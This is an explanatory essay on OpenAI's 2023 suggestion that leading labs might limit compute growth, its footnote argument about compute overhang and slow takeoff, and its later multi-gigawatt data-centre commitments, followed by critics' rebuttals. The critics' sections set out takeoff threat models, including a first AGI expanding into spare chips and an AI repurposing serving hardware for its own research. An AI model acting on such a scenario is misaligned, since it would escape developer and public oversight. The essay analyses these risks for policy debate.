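# OpenAI's 2023 call to limit compute growth and its later compute build-out

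## What OpenAI said about compute in 2023

In February 2023 OpenAI published a statement called *Planning for AGI and beyond*. One sentence in it suggested that the most advanced AI developers might at some point have to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and the author of that statement, said the company had committed to about 30 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, roughly the output of thirty large nuclear reactors, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion over the years. On his blog the same year, he called the planned construction "the coolest and most important infrastructure project ever" and described more compute as "the literal key to increasing revenue".

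Some readers think OpenAI reversed its position. Others think it carried out its announced plan to build early, or that its call to limit compute growth was always conditional and OpenAI has since renewed it. Much of the disagreement comes from the 2023 wording, which is narrower and more hedged than it first appears.

### The terms

Training a model means running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. A developer may do this for months on thousands of chips, and uses additional compute for experiments that never become products. Serving, also called inference, means running a finished model to answer users' requests. The same chips can often do both, so a company can switch a data centre from one to the other. OpenAI's sentence was about the compute used to train new models and do the research around that training.

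OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. "Timelines" are how long it takes to reach AGI, and "takeoff" is the passage from the first AGI to far more capable successors. People call a takeoff slow or fast according to how long it lasts, but they disagree on the numbers. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a fast takeoff as one that takes days or even hours, while Altman's own example of a fast one lasted a year. People also differ on when takeoff starts. Tom Davidson, in a report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concentrated on the period before AGI, from systems that fall short of humans but already have a huge impact up to human level. In its 2023 remarks, OpenAI meant the period that begins with AGI.

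A compute overhang is existing computing power that someone could quickly use for AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the first AGI needs ten thousand chips to run. If only a hundred thousand suitable chips exist, at most ten copies can run at once, and anyone who wants more has to wait for more chips to be made. With a hundred million chips, ten thousand copies could run as soon as someone obtained the chips, and many of them could do AI research. The worry is that progress that would otherwise have taken years of construction could then happen suddenly.

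### The call to limit compute growth

The sentence on compute appears under the heading "The short term", in a paragraph about outside checks on developers. OpenAI called three of these checks important: independent audits before efforts like its own release new systems, which it promised to say more about later that year; public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model; and government insight into training runs above a certain scale. It was more tentative about independent review before the training of future systems starts and about the limit on compute growth, introducing both with the words "At some point, it may be important".

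OpenAI also addressed the proposal to "the most advanced efforts" as a group, which would have to agree on it. OpenAI did not offer to hold back alone or say what it would do if a rival refused. The agreement would limit the rate of growth, so letting training compute double every year would satisfy the wording, and after five years each developer could be using thirty-two times as much as at the start. The wording does not cover serving compute, so a company could still build data centres for its users without limit. OpenAI did not specify a date, an acceptable growth rate, an event that would show it was time to set a limit, or who would decide.

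OpenAI had already made a more definite promise in its Charter, which Altman cited in the same post. It promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before OpenAI did, and to start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), found plenty of gaps in that clause, such as who judges the odds and which projects count as safety-conscious, and asked for firmer rules on what would trigger it. Still, the clause specifies an actor, an action and a rough trigger, while OpenAI's remark about compute specifies only an action.

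In the February post, OpenAI said only once that it would change course by itself, and that was about releasing models. If the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, the company "would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". Altman had shown a draft to several outside reviewers, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. Soares's *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (2023) sets the draft and final text side by side, and the draft lacks the words "around continuous deployment". Soares had told Altman that the passage was too vague to follow. The final wording is clearer but narrower, since a promise to change "our plans" could also have covered training and compute.

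Altman returned to slowing down in the section "The long term", where he endorsed it more directly than anywhere else in the post. Writing about AI that can speed up its own progress, he said that coordination among developers to slow down "at critical junctures will likely be important". He added that society might need the time to adapt, even if the technical problem of making AI do what people intend did not require it. The passage does not mention compute or describe a critical juncture. Altman left the sentence unchanged after review, although Soares had objected that the only plan he had heard for it was to keep deploying models and hope to learn something, which he did not expect to help much against a sudden takeoff.

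The open-ended timing drew the sharpest criticism. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He asked whether there is any single moment at which a danger like that "becomes" real, and whether a company with money at stake would ever admit that the moment had arrived. He did grant that the promise was more believable from an AI company, because there are serious arguments for moving quickly with weak systems and carefully with strong ones. (He went on to doubt those arguments.)

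On 22 March 2023, less than four weeks after the post, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, quoted the compute sentence in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), and answered: "We agree. That point is now." OpenAI's February post had given no way to tell whether "that point" had come. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. This went further than OpenAI's suggestion, since it meant a halt at a fixed level of capability rather than slower growth in compute. The letter has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Altman replied that it lacked most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time.

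### Short timelines and slow takeoff

Altman put the argument that reaching AGI early is safer in a less prominent place, the first footnote, which is attached to the sentence where he rejects stopping AGI development forever. The post's copy on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, is titled *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. It includes the full footnote and repeats the passage in the main text. Some stored versions of OpenAI's page have the footnote markers but not the notes. This is no sign that OpenAI withdrew the argument. Soares's comparison has a marker at that sentence in both the draft and final text, and so does Longterm Wiki's March 2026 capture of *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. The notice OpenAI added to the page in October 2025 is about outdated information on the company's structure, not compute.

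In the footnote, Altman sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. "Many of us", he wrote, thought the safest of the four combinations was short timelines with a slow takeoff. A month later he explained the same scheme on Lex Fridman's podcast, saying that takeoff might begin next year or in twenty years, and might then last one year or ten (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*).

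| | Slow takeoff (for example, ten years) | Fast takeoff (for example, one year) |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines (takeoff begins next year) | Safest, in the view of many at OpenAI: less compute overhang, easier coordination, time to learn and adapt | Less overhang, but little time to react once takeoff begins; Altman said he was "very afraid" of fast takeoffs |
| Long timelines (takeoff begins in twenty years) | More years to prepare, but Altman thought a slow takeoff harder to achieve this way | More years to prepare, then a large overhang and a sudden change |

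Altman discussed only the first combination at any length. The other cells follow from his argument and from brief remarks on the podcast. Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A slow takeoff is safer than a fast one, because people have time to work out by experiment how to make AI safe, and time to adapt.
2. Takeoff is likely to be slower if there is less spare compute for the first AGI and its makers to expand into.
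3. Spare compute builds up over the years, as chips become cheaper and more plentiful whether or not anyone has built AGI.
4. So an AGI that arrives early is likely to have a slower takeoff than one that arrives late.
5. Early arrival also makes it easier for developers to coordinate.
6. Short timelines with a slow takeoff are therefore the safest combination.

Steps 2 and 3 are not in the footnote. Altman wrote only that an early AGI would probably have a slower takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang", but that reasoning depends on both assumptions. The assumption that spare compute builds up anyway matters most for what came later. It seems to rest on a scenario in which the world delays AGI for ten years while the chip industry keeps improving its products for other customers. By the end of the decade, a small cluster of machines might run what would have needed a giant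 one at the start. In this scenario, the supply of chips grows more or less by itself, and AI developers choose only how soon to use it. The footnote does not cover the case in which AI companies themselves cause the supply to grow.

Altman gave no reason for the claim about coordination either, but a few lines earlier the same footnote suggests a likely one. He listed among the "gifts" of recent years that AGI seems to require huge amounts of compute, so the world will know who is working on it. A few visible developers can negotiate more easily than many hidden ones, and cheaper chips would eventually allow many hidden developers to work on AGI. One commenter on the Alignment Forum was willing to accept that short timelines could help, but only if the leading developer actually worked on coordination. The commenter thought the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI closer while making the race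 worse, and suspected that Altman had found a justification for something he wanted to do anyway. It is hard to test that suspicion from a text, but the point about coordination can be checked against what developers did afterwards.

Even if every step of the argument is granted, the conclusion does not yet follow, because the two advantages of early arrival have to be weighed against having fewer years for safety research before AGI exists. Alexander called this loss "burning timeline". He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the trade is worthwhile only if moving faster now gains real time later, a little time near the dangerous systems is worth a lot of time today, and everyone involved behaves well at the end. He was sceptical of all three. Most of the alignment researchers he had talked to told him they already had plenty to do with existing models, so more advanced ones would help them less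 than the argument assumes.

Alexander also guessed at OpenAI's reasoning about compute. In his version, if researchers push hard now, they find most of the easy ways to get more out of a given machine, and further progress then depends on buying bigger machines. That is conspicuous and also slow, because a company that has just spent $100 million on computers will need time to come up with $1 billion. If researchers hold off, the easy improvements stay undiscovered until an AI somewhat smarter than people finds them. That AI could then leap ahead on hardware that is already running, perhaps without anyone noticing. Alexander traces the danger to undiscovered methods rather than to the accumulating chips in Altman's footnote, but in both accounts existing machines suddenly become far more powerful. Alexander's version explicitly depends on compute growing slowly.

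The argument appeared in a footnote and was worded as staff opinion ("Many of us think"), which does not establish that it was company strategy. Altman went further on the podcast. According to The Singju Post, he called a short timeline with a slow takeoff "the most likely good world" and said "we optimize the company to have maximum impact in that world". He acknowledged that other outcomes were possible and said that OpenAI's decisions were weighted towards this one. By Altman's account, the reasoning guided what the company did, so it is fair to judge OpenAI's later decisions by it.

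The reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the same post's call to limit compute growth. If developers agree to slow the growth of training compute while factories keep making chips, spare compute accumulates, and developers can use it all at once when the agreement ends. Such a limit would produce the overhang that Altman wanted to avoid. The two ideas can still be compatible if developers move quickly while systems are weak, leaving little hardware unused, and then slow down for a fairly short time when systems become dangerous. The phrases "at some point" and "critical junctures" fit that order, but Altman did not spell it out. A limit that also restrained chip production would avoid the problem too, but he did not propose one.

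### From compute to capability

Three months later, OpenAI changed what it proposed to limit. On 22 May it published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They used "superintelligence" to mean systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day.

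For this, they thought the world needed "some degree of coordination among the leading development efforts", firmer wording than February's "may be important". They suggested two ways to get it. Major governments could set up a single project that many existing efforts would join, or developers could agree to limit the growth of AI capability at the frontier, meaning in the most advanced models, to a certain rate per year. They did not specify the rate. They did propose an enforcer, which the February post had not done. This would be an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. It would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. Companies could begin by adopting parts of this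 voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Below the threshold, the three wanted companies and open-source projects to be able to develop models without licences or audits.

In May, OpenAI moved its proposed limit from compute to capability, which is harder to verify. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, but capability has to be tested, and people dispute the tests. A cap on capability would, however, cover faster progress from better methods, which a cap on compute would leave unrestricted. OpenAI still saw a role for monitoring compute, writing that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making an international authority workable. Under the February wording, the data centres built later would count against a limit if OpenAI used them to create models. Under the May proposal, even data centres used entirely for training would count only if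 the resulting models improved faster than the agreed rate.

The three founders also explained why they did not propose stopping altogether. The benefits of superintelligence were too attractive, they wrote, the cost of building it was falling every year, and the number of groups trying was rising rapidly. Stopping them all would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. The falling cost also underlies the overhang argument, since every year of delay makes the hardware cheaper for whoever breaks the ban. This is an argument against a permanent stop, and OpenAI proposed a slowdown in the same document. But falling costs could also make a slowdown harder to enforce. An authority can track compute and energy only while frontier training needs sites too large to hide, and if costs kept falling as the three expected, more and more developers could reach the same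 capability without such a site.

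## What OpenAI has committed to build since then

OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and about 1.9 GW two years later, according to *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) by Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer. By then OpenAI also had plans and deals for about 30 GW.

News reports often list such numbers together, although some are for running machines and others come from little more than talks with investors. This section uses three labels to distinguish them. A figure is "announced" if OpenAI or the press has made a plan or target public. It is "contracted" if OpenAI has signed an agreement with a supplier, even if the agreement still has conditions. It is "built and powered" if the chips are running.

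Companies also measure data centre power in two ways. IT power is what the computing equipment can draw, while facility power adds cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates data centre sizes from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, puts facility power 20 to 50% above IT power.

### The plans and deals of 2024 and 2025

In February 2024, a year after Altman's footnote about spare compute, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking investors for a project to expand the world's chip-making capacity. Its sources said the project might need as much as $7 trillion. OpenAI never announced a project of that size, so the figure is evidence of what Altman was discussing and does not belong in a total of OpenAI's commitments.

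The first large public plan was Stargate, which Altman announced alongside President Trump at the White House in January 2025. The main partners were OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the cloud company Oracle, and they said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years. OpenAI had also committed to securing 10 GW of capacity in the United States by 2029, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

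In July OpenAI and Oracle agreed on 4.5 GW of new Stargate capacity at a cost of more than $300 billion, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. Most of the buildings did not exist yet, so Oracle did not expect revenue from the contract until 2027 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In September Nvidia, which makes most of the chips OpenAI uses, announced a partnership to deploy 10 GW of its systems and to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as they were deployed. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested that more would follow, calling this "the first 10 gigawatts" in NVIDIA's account of the deal.

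In October OpenAI added 6 GW of chips from AMD and 10 GW of chips that it would design with Broadcom. That year it also signed or enlarged cloud contracts worth $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion over seven years with Amazon, and $22.4 billion with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists planned sites abroad alongside the American ones.

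Adding up the gigawatts in all these deals would count some of them twice, because one deal can cover a data centre and another the chips inside it. At the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips, Nvidia made them and OpenAI uses them. A gigawatt supplied this way could appear in both a deal with Oracle and a deal with Nvidia.

In October 2025, Altman put OpenAI's totals at about $1.4 trillion and 30 GW, figures meant to cover its whole build-out. Fortune (2025) overstated the position when it wrote that OpenAI had "already committed" the money. The cloud contracts with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave come to about $610 billion, less than half of the total, and OpenAI signed the Amazon contract only after Altman had given his figure. Much of the remainder depended on the chip deals, but OpenAI had only a letter of intent with Nvidia and a term sheet with Broadcom.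 The Information (2025) reported that, before the latest round of deals, OpenAI had contracts for around 8 GW by 2028. The same report described a goal of hundreds of gigawatts within eight years as aspirational.

### The lower figure of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it was now aiming for roughly $600 billion of compute spending through 2030, according to a source cited in the Reuters story *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (The Manila Times, 2026). That is less than half of the earlier $1.4 trillion, but it covers about five years, while Altman had spread the larger sum over about eight. The yearly average therefore fell by about a third, from $175 billion to $120 billion. The actual cut may be smaller, because under the earlier plan OpenAI would have spent more in the later years, when more sites would be open.

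In September the Financial Times reported on a presentation that OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal, which put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. Stan pointed out in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) that this is 43% more than the February figure, but cautioned that the July category may be broader, which could explain part of the rise. Some of the rise is probably real, because OODA Loop relayed a separate 2026 report of an increase to around $750 billion, which its source attributed to new agreements with cloud companies. At face value, $856 billion over five years is about $171 billion a year, almost the same as the average implied by Altman's totals in October 2025.

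OpenAI's spending figure fell, but its capacity target did not. In a 2026 memo to investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", the company wrote that it had identified over 8 GW of capacity and was "planning 30GW by 2030", according to Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. A source told Key Context that OpenAI could see where another 14 GW would come from, which leaves about 8 GW of the target unaccounted for.

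OpenAI could keep the target and lower the spending because it expects other companies to pay for most of the construction and recover the cost in rent over many years. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion for 824 megawatts (MW) of IT power. At that price, 30 GW would cost more than $1.1 trillion. Neither $600 billion nor $856 billion would be enough to buy that capacity outright by 2030, though either might cover the first years of rent.

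OpenAI's ability to pay even the rent depends on very fast sales growth. Its revenue was $13 billion in 2025, according to The Manila Times. In February, Fortune (2026) reported, the company projected more than $280 billion for 2030, and by July it was projecting $350 billion. From 2026 to 2030, OpenAI would spend $278 billion more than it takes in, according to Stan's account of the July presentation.

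### From building to renting

The Stargate partners originally described the venture as a new company that would build data centres for OpenAI, with SoftBank responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. By June 2026, Hsiao was describing a "pivot from building to renting compute" in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (2026). OpenAI's accounts fit that description. The company had no debt and only $46 million of capital spending in a quarter (Dina, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, 2026), less than 0.2% of the estimated cost of Abilene.

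The change was greater in OpenAI's plans than in its practice, because it had never owned much computing capacity. Its cloud partners own virtually all the capacity it uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Friar describes the policy as "partnering rather than owning", with flexible contracts and capital committed "in tranches against real demand signals". If OpenAI commits money in stages, it may be able to withhold later parts of the contracted sums when demand disappoints, but the companies have not published enough of the terms to show how much.

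### Delays and a cancelled expansion

Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, finished the first two buildings in about twelve months, faster than any other project that the data-centre research firm Cleanview has timed. Crusoe had ordered gas turbines to generate power on the site and avoid waiting years for a grid connection. But in the first winter, problems with power and cooling equipment took Abilene offline for days at a time, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Crusoe had planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but Cleanview reported in June that they were still not running.

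On-site power was also expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips. Cleanview gives $9 billion to $11 billion as typical for an empty building with a power supply. Amazon used grid power for a site in Indiana that it built for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and the site passed 1 GW in March 2026.

That month OpenAI also dropped a plan to enlarge Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 GW of facility power. It decided to put the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site (Epoch AI, *OpenAI Stargate*, 2026), so the construction went ahead for a different user.

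The other sites have had setbacks too. In March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have brought gas to the Stargate site there. Cleanview thought further objections from environmental groups could delay the project by years. SoftBank had expected to open a data centre in Lordstown, Ohio, in 2026, but in April Epoch AI found cleared land and no large-scale data-centre construction. By then the town had banned future data centres.

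The developer of the site in Shackelford County, Texas, had aimed to hand over the first building in late 2026. State filings now list February 2027 as the end of construction, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months to that date to estimate when the building will be fully operational.

### "Secured" capacity, Georgia and Ohio

On 29 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States, more than three years ahead of the 2029 deadline. It had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. Nobody can build 3 GW of data centres in 90 days, so "secured" must refer mainly to agreements for future capacity. The target was always to obtain rights to capacity, which is much quicker than getting machines to run. A week before the announcement, Oracle had said that 200 MW was running at Abilene.

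OpenAI did not list the sites included in the total. Epoch AI counted seven US sites as Stargate locations that month, with a combined planned facility power of a little over 9 GW. The 10 GW probably includes capacity elsewhere, unless OpenAI measured it differently.

A project in Georgia with a planned 3.2 GW followed in July (Collins, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*, 2026). OpenAI calls it Project Camellia and says the site is designed around the work its customers need done. The $30 billion OpenAI is spending comes to about $9.4 billion per gigawatt. That figure almost certainly excludes the chips, because it is within Cleanview's range for a building with power but no chips and is about a quarter of the estimated cost per gigawatt at Abilene.

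On 17 August, OpenAI signed the largest single agreement, a 20-year lease for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium plant. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and run the campus. According to OpenAI (2026), the first 800 MW should be available in 2028, and construction will continue until 2032. OpenAI starts paying only as finished capacity becomes available. The project still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

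Some reports describe the campus as 10 GW and others as roughly 8 GW. OpenAI uses the smaller figure, which is IT power, the amount available to the computing equipment. The larger figure is the power supply. SoftBank and SB Energy plan at least 10 GW of new generation to support the 8 GW of computing, as StorageReview explains in *NVIDIA, OpenAI, and SB Energy Detail the 8 IT-GW PORTS-Pike Technology Campus*. A supply 25% larger than the IT load is about what Epoch AI's range for overhead suggests. Deutscher used the larger number in the headline of *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026), where readers could easily mistake it for the size of OpenAI's lease.

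Nvidia's part in the deal is also easy to misread. It agreed "to spend as much as $105 billion", in the words of Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). By StorageReview's account of Nvidia's regulatory filing, the sum is the upper limit of a guarantee on the first 4.25 GW:

1. The guarantee takes effect once the site is ready for service, which Nvidia expects in 2028.
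2. If OpenAI becomes insolvent or misses its lease payments, SB Energy can look for a new tenant or sell the site.
3. If that brings in less than a guaranteed minimum value for the lease, Nvidia pays the difference, up to $105 billion in total.
4. Nvidia can also take over the lease itself, or wait for up to a year while paying some of the project's costs.
5. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia whatever the guarantee costs it.

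Nvidia owes nothing under the guarantee if OpenAI pays its rent, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a good credit rating. Nvidia's direct investment is much smaller, a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. But with the arrangement in place, lenders and builders can count on the campus having a paying user even if OpenAI fails, and a finished campus would probably stay in use, by Nvidia or another tenant.

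On 5 November OpenAI made further commitments, none of which added capacity. It promised to pay in full for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres need, to cut their power use when demand on the grid is high, and to stop asking local officials for non-disclosure agreements. It also promised to publish construction plans before work begins, as Deutscher wrote in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (2026). Two days earlier the Democrats had won both houses of Congress on a campaign that backed curbs on data-centre construction, and voters had approved dozens of local measures against AI infrastructure. The promises may help OpenAI get the announced sites approved.

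The table lists the main plans and deals. The sums overlap, and so do the gigawatts.

| Date | Plan or deal | Size | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Altman's chip-making project | Up to $7 trillion | Press report only |
| January 2025 | Stargate | $500 billion; 10 GW by 2029 | Announced; OpenAI counts more than 10 GW as "secured"; Abilene is running |
| July to September 2025 | Oracle | More than $300 billion; 4.5 GW | Contracted; sites under construction |
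| September 2025 | Nvidia | 10 GW; investment of up to $100 billion | Announced as a letter of intent; in February 2026 Nvidia was finalising a $30 billion investment |
| October 2025 | AMD | 6 GW of chips | Contracted, in stages |
| October 2025 | Broadcom | 10 GW of chips | Announced on the basis of a term sheet |
| 2025 | Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave | About $310 billion together | Contracted |
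| October 2025 | Altman's overall total | About $1.4 trillion; 30 GW | Announced; a mix of contracts and looser plans |
| July 2026 | Georgia | $30 billion; 3.2 GW | Announced |
| August 2026 | Ohio lease | About 8 GW of IT power | Contracted, with conditions; first 800 MW due in 2028 |

### What is running

Abilene is the only Stargate site where Epoch AI has found working AI chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which tracks the site building by building, puts its IT power at 206 MW at the end of 2025. On 10 September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, so that figure is well established. The last two have likely opened since, bringing the total to 824 MW. Epoch AI estimates that they opened around the beginning of November, but it inferred this from the pace of earlier buildings because Oracle had given no date.

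In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI listed Abilene at 0.6 GW of facility power. Five days later, after Oracle's statement about 200 MW, it cut the figure to about 0.3 GW, according to its *Changelog*. Buildings that look finished from above can take months to start operating.

When Epoch AI last updated its estimates, between May and July 2026, it had nothing running at the other large sites:

- Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 1,750 MW of IT power for the end of 2028.
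- At Shackelford it expects the first 140 MW in August 2027 and the full 1,400 MW in November 2028.
- Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, on a site in central Texas, projects 857 MW.
- Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* projects 988 MW for late 2028.
- Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* projects 902 MW, also for late 2028.

With Abilene, these six sites would have about 6.7 GW of IT power, and about 12% of that is running. Most of the rest is due in 2028, so a delay of a few months at several sites would push much of Stargate into 2029.

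Stargate provides only part of the computing power OpenAI uses. At the end of 2025, Abilene's 206 MW made up about a tenth of the company's 1.9 GW, and the rest came mostly from cloud companies' other data centres. For example, Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user of a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that had 369 MW in May 2026. OpenAI's target for 2030 is nearly twice the combined 15.7 GW of IT power at the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI covers worldwide.

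### How fast OpenAI's compute has grown

Friar's figures for OpenAI's compute capacity are 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. Epoch AI reads them as year-end IT power. On that reading, capacity tripled in 2024 and grew about 3.2-fold in 2025. It grew 9.5-fold over the two years, an average of about 3.1-fold a year. The 2023 figure is so small that rounding it affects the average. The Information put OpenAI's capacity at the start of 2024 at 230 MW, which would lower the average to about 2.9-fold.

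OpenAI's compute grew fast but fell short of its plans. During 2025 the company expected to end the year with about 2.4 GW, according to a person who spoke to The Information. It ended the year with about a fifth less.

Power figures understate the growth in computing, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison. By this method, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 384,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a factor of about 4.5. A second method, based on OpenAI's spending on cloud services, gives 506,000 and 1.64 million, a factor of about 3.2. The two estimates are close for 2025 but further apart for 2024, so the growth factor is less certain than the 2025 total.

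OpenAI has not published a comparable capacity figure for 2026. According to Epoch AI, it committed to spending about $50 billion on compute during the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If capacity also tripled, OpenAI would end the year with about 5.7 GW, an increase of 3.8 GW. Abilene has added about 0.6 GW of that increase, so cloud companies' other sites would have to supply the rest.

Reaching 30 GW by the end of 2030 would require slower growth than this. That is about 16 times the 2025 capacity, or growth of 1.7 times a year for five years. With better chips, computing power would grow faster than capacity. If all 30 GW ran chips as efficient as those Epoch AI projects for New Mexico in 2028, OpenAI would have about fifty times as much computing power as in 2025, which is growth of 2.2 times a year. These rates include compute for both serving and training models, while the 2023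 call concerned only training.

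## The case that the build-out contradicts the 2023 argument

Critics accused OpenAI of contradicting itself before it signed any of its large 2025 deals. The journalist Garrison Lovely published *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024) the day after the Wall Street Journal reported Altman's $7 trillion chip plan. Lovely predicted that Altman would never raise that much, but wrote that even one per cent of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment.

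### Lovely's argument

Lovely started from two claims in Altman's footnote, that a slow takeoff is safer and that a smaller compute overhang makes a slow takeoff more likely. To supply the missing mechanism, he argued that the first human-level AI will probably need close to the most compute that anyone can afford or build. If it needs still more to improve, its progress will depend on how quickly new chips arrive. Chips were scarce at the time, so by this reasoning Altman was trying to end a shortage that acted as a safeguard.

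Reaching AGI early leaves fewer years to prepare, but in his footnote, Altman presented a slower takeoff as the compensating benefit. More chips bring AGI closer by letting developers train larger models sooner, and they speed up the takeoff by giving the first AGI more hardware to expand into. The chip plan therefore moves the world away from short timelines with a slow takeoff, which Altman thought the safest of his four combinations, and towards short timelines with a fast takeoff.

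Lovely also raised an objection that does not depend on takeoff speed. Altman had written that safety research should advance relative to capability. Lovely answered that cheaper compute speeds AI up "without any necessary increase in understanding".

The table lists the steps of the critics' case and the main reply to each.

| Step | Reply that attacks it |
|---|---|
| 1. A slow takeoff is safer than a fast one. | Few people in this debate dispute it, and Altman asserted it himself. |
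| 2. The first AGI will need more chips to improve, so a shortage of chips slows takeoff. | Better methods could let it improve on the machines it already has. |
| 3. OpenAI's plans enlarge the world's supply of chips. | The chip industry would have expanded anyway, or OpenAI is only taking chips that others would have used. |
| 4. The first AGI will be able to expand into the added chips. | Developers put new chips to work as they arrive, so no large idle stock builds up. |
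| 5. OpenAI has therefore lost its reason for moving early. | Holding back would lead to a burst of catch-up growth later, and Altman had other reasons for moving early, such as easier coordination. |

The growth of OpenAI's computing power illustrates what is at stake in step 4. If, as before, one copy of the first AGI needs ten thousand chips, OpenAI had enough for 38 copies at the end of 2024, when it had the equivalent of 384,000 H100 chips by Epoch AI's main estimate. A year later it had enough for 174. If it reached 30 GW with the chips Epoch AI projects for 2028, it would have enough for more than 8,000. Nobody knows how many chips a copy would need, but the number of copies would grow by the same factor regardless. Most of these chips will be serving users, so the critics also have to assume that OpenAI, or an AI acting on its own, could switch them to research quickly.

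### The bottleneck objection

In an online discussion of Lovely's article, one reader defended the chip plan by suggesting that whatever brings AGI sooner also makes takeoff slower. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used two thought experiments to show that this cannot be a general rule. If all the technical and economic progress of the next century happened overnight, AGI would arrive at once and takeoff would last about a day. If everyone on Earth slept for twenty years and then resumed where they left off, AGI would arrive twenty years later and takeoff would be just as fast.

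Byrnes argued that the bottleneck on progress determines takeoff speed, so people can speed up everything else and still have a slow takeoff. Most people who expect AGI to come from something like present methods, apparently including Altman in 2023, think the limited number of chips is at least a large part of that bottleneck, so making more chips is the last thing they should do. Byrnes said anyone who disagrees should name a different bottleneck and explain how they know.

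This strengthens Lovely's case by separating two things "moving early" can mean. OpenAI could have done AI research quickly with whatever chips the market supplied, which would have fit the footnote's reasoning. Increasing the supply of chips is a separate decision, and nothing in the footnote recommends it.

The objection also holds up fairly well if better methods matter more than chips. Byrnes worried about a sudden breakthrough in methods, which he said would be more dangerous if there were many suitable chips to run it on. A reader who works on AI chips replied that the new factories would make specialised chips that a very different kind of AI might be unable to use. Byrnes answered that factory owners make whatever is most profitable, and that a large supply of specialised chips would push other manufacturers towards general-purpose ones. The reader who had defended the plan eventually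 admitted that he might have been carried away by the idea of overhangs. He then relied on step 3, saying that any resulting chip factories would probably have been built anyway.

### Promises of later restraint

Scott Alexander's comparison of OpenAI with an oil company challenges the other half of the 2023 position, the promise to be careful when it matters. On Astral Codex Ten, he extended the comparison by imagining that environmentalists expect to have solar power ready by 2045, but the oil company then invents a "super-oil" that will put every major city under water by 2031. The environmentalists would be angry however good the company's promises were. Alexander based the example on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the expected arrival of superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031. That left safety researchers eight years instead of twenty, although he suspected the forecasters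 had overreacted.

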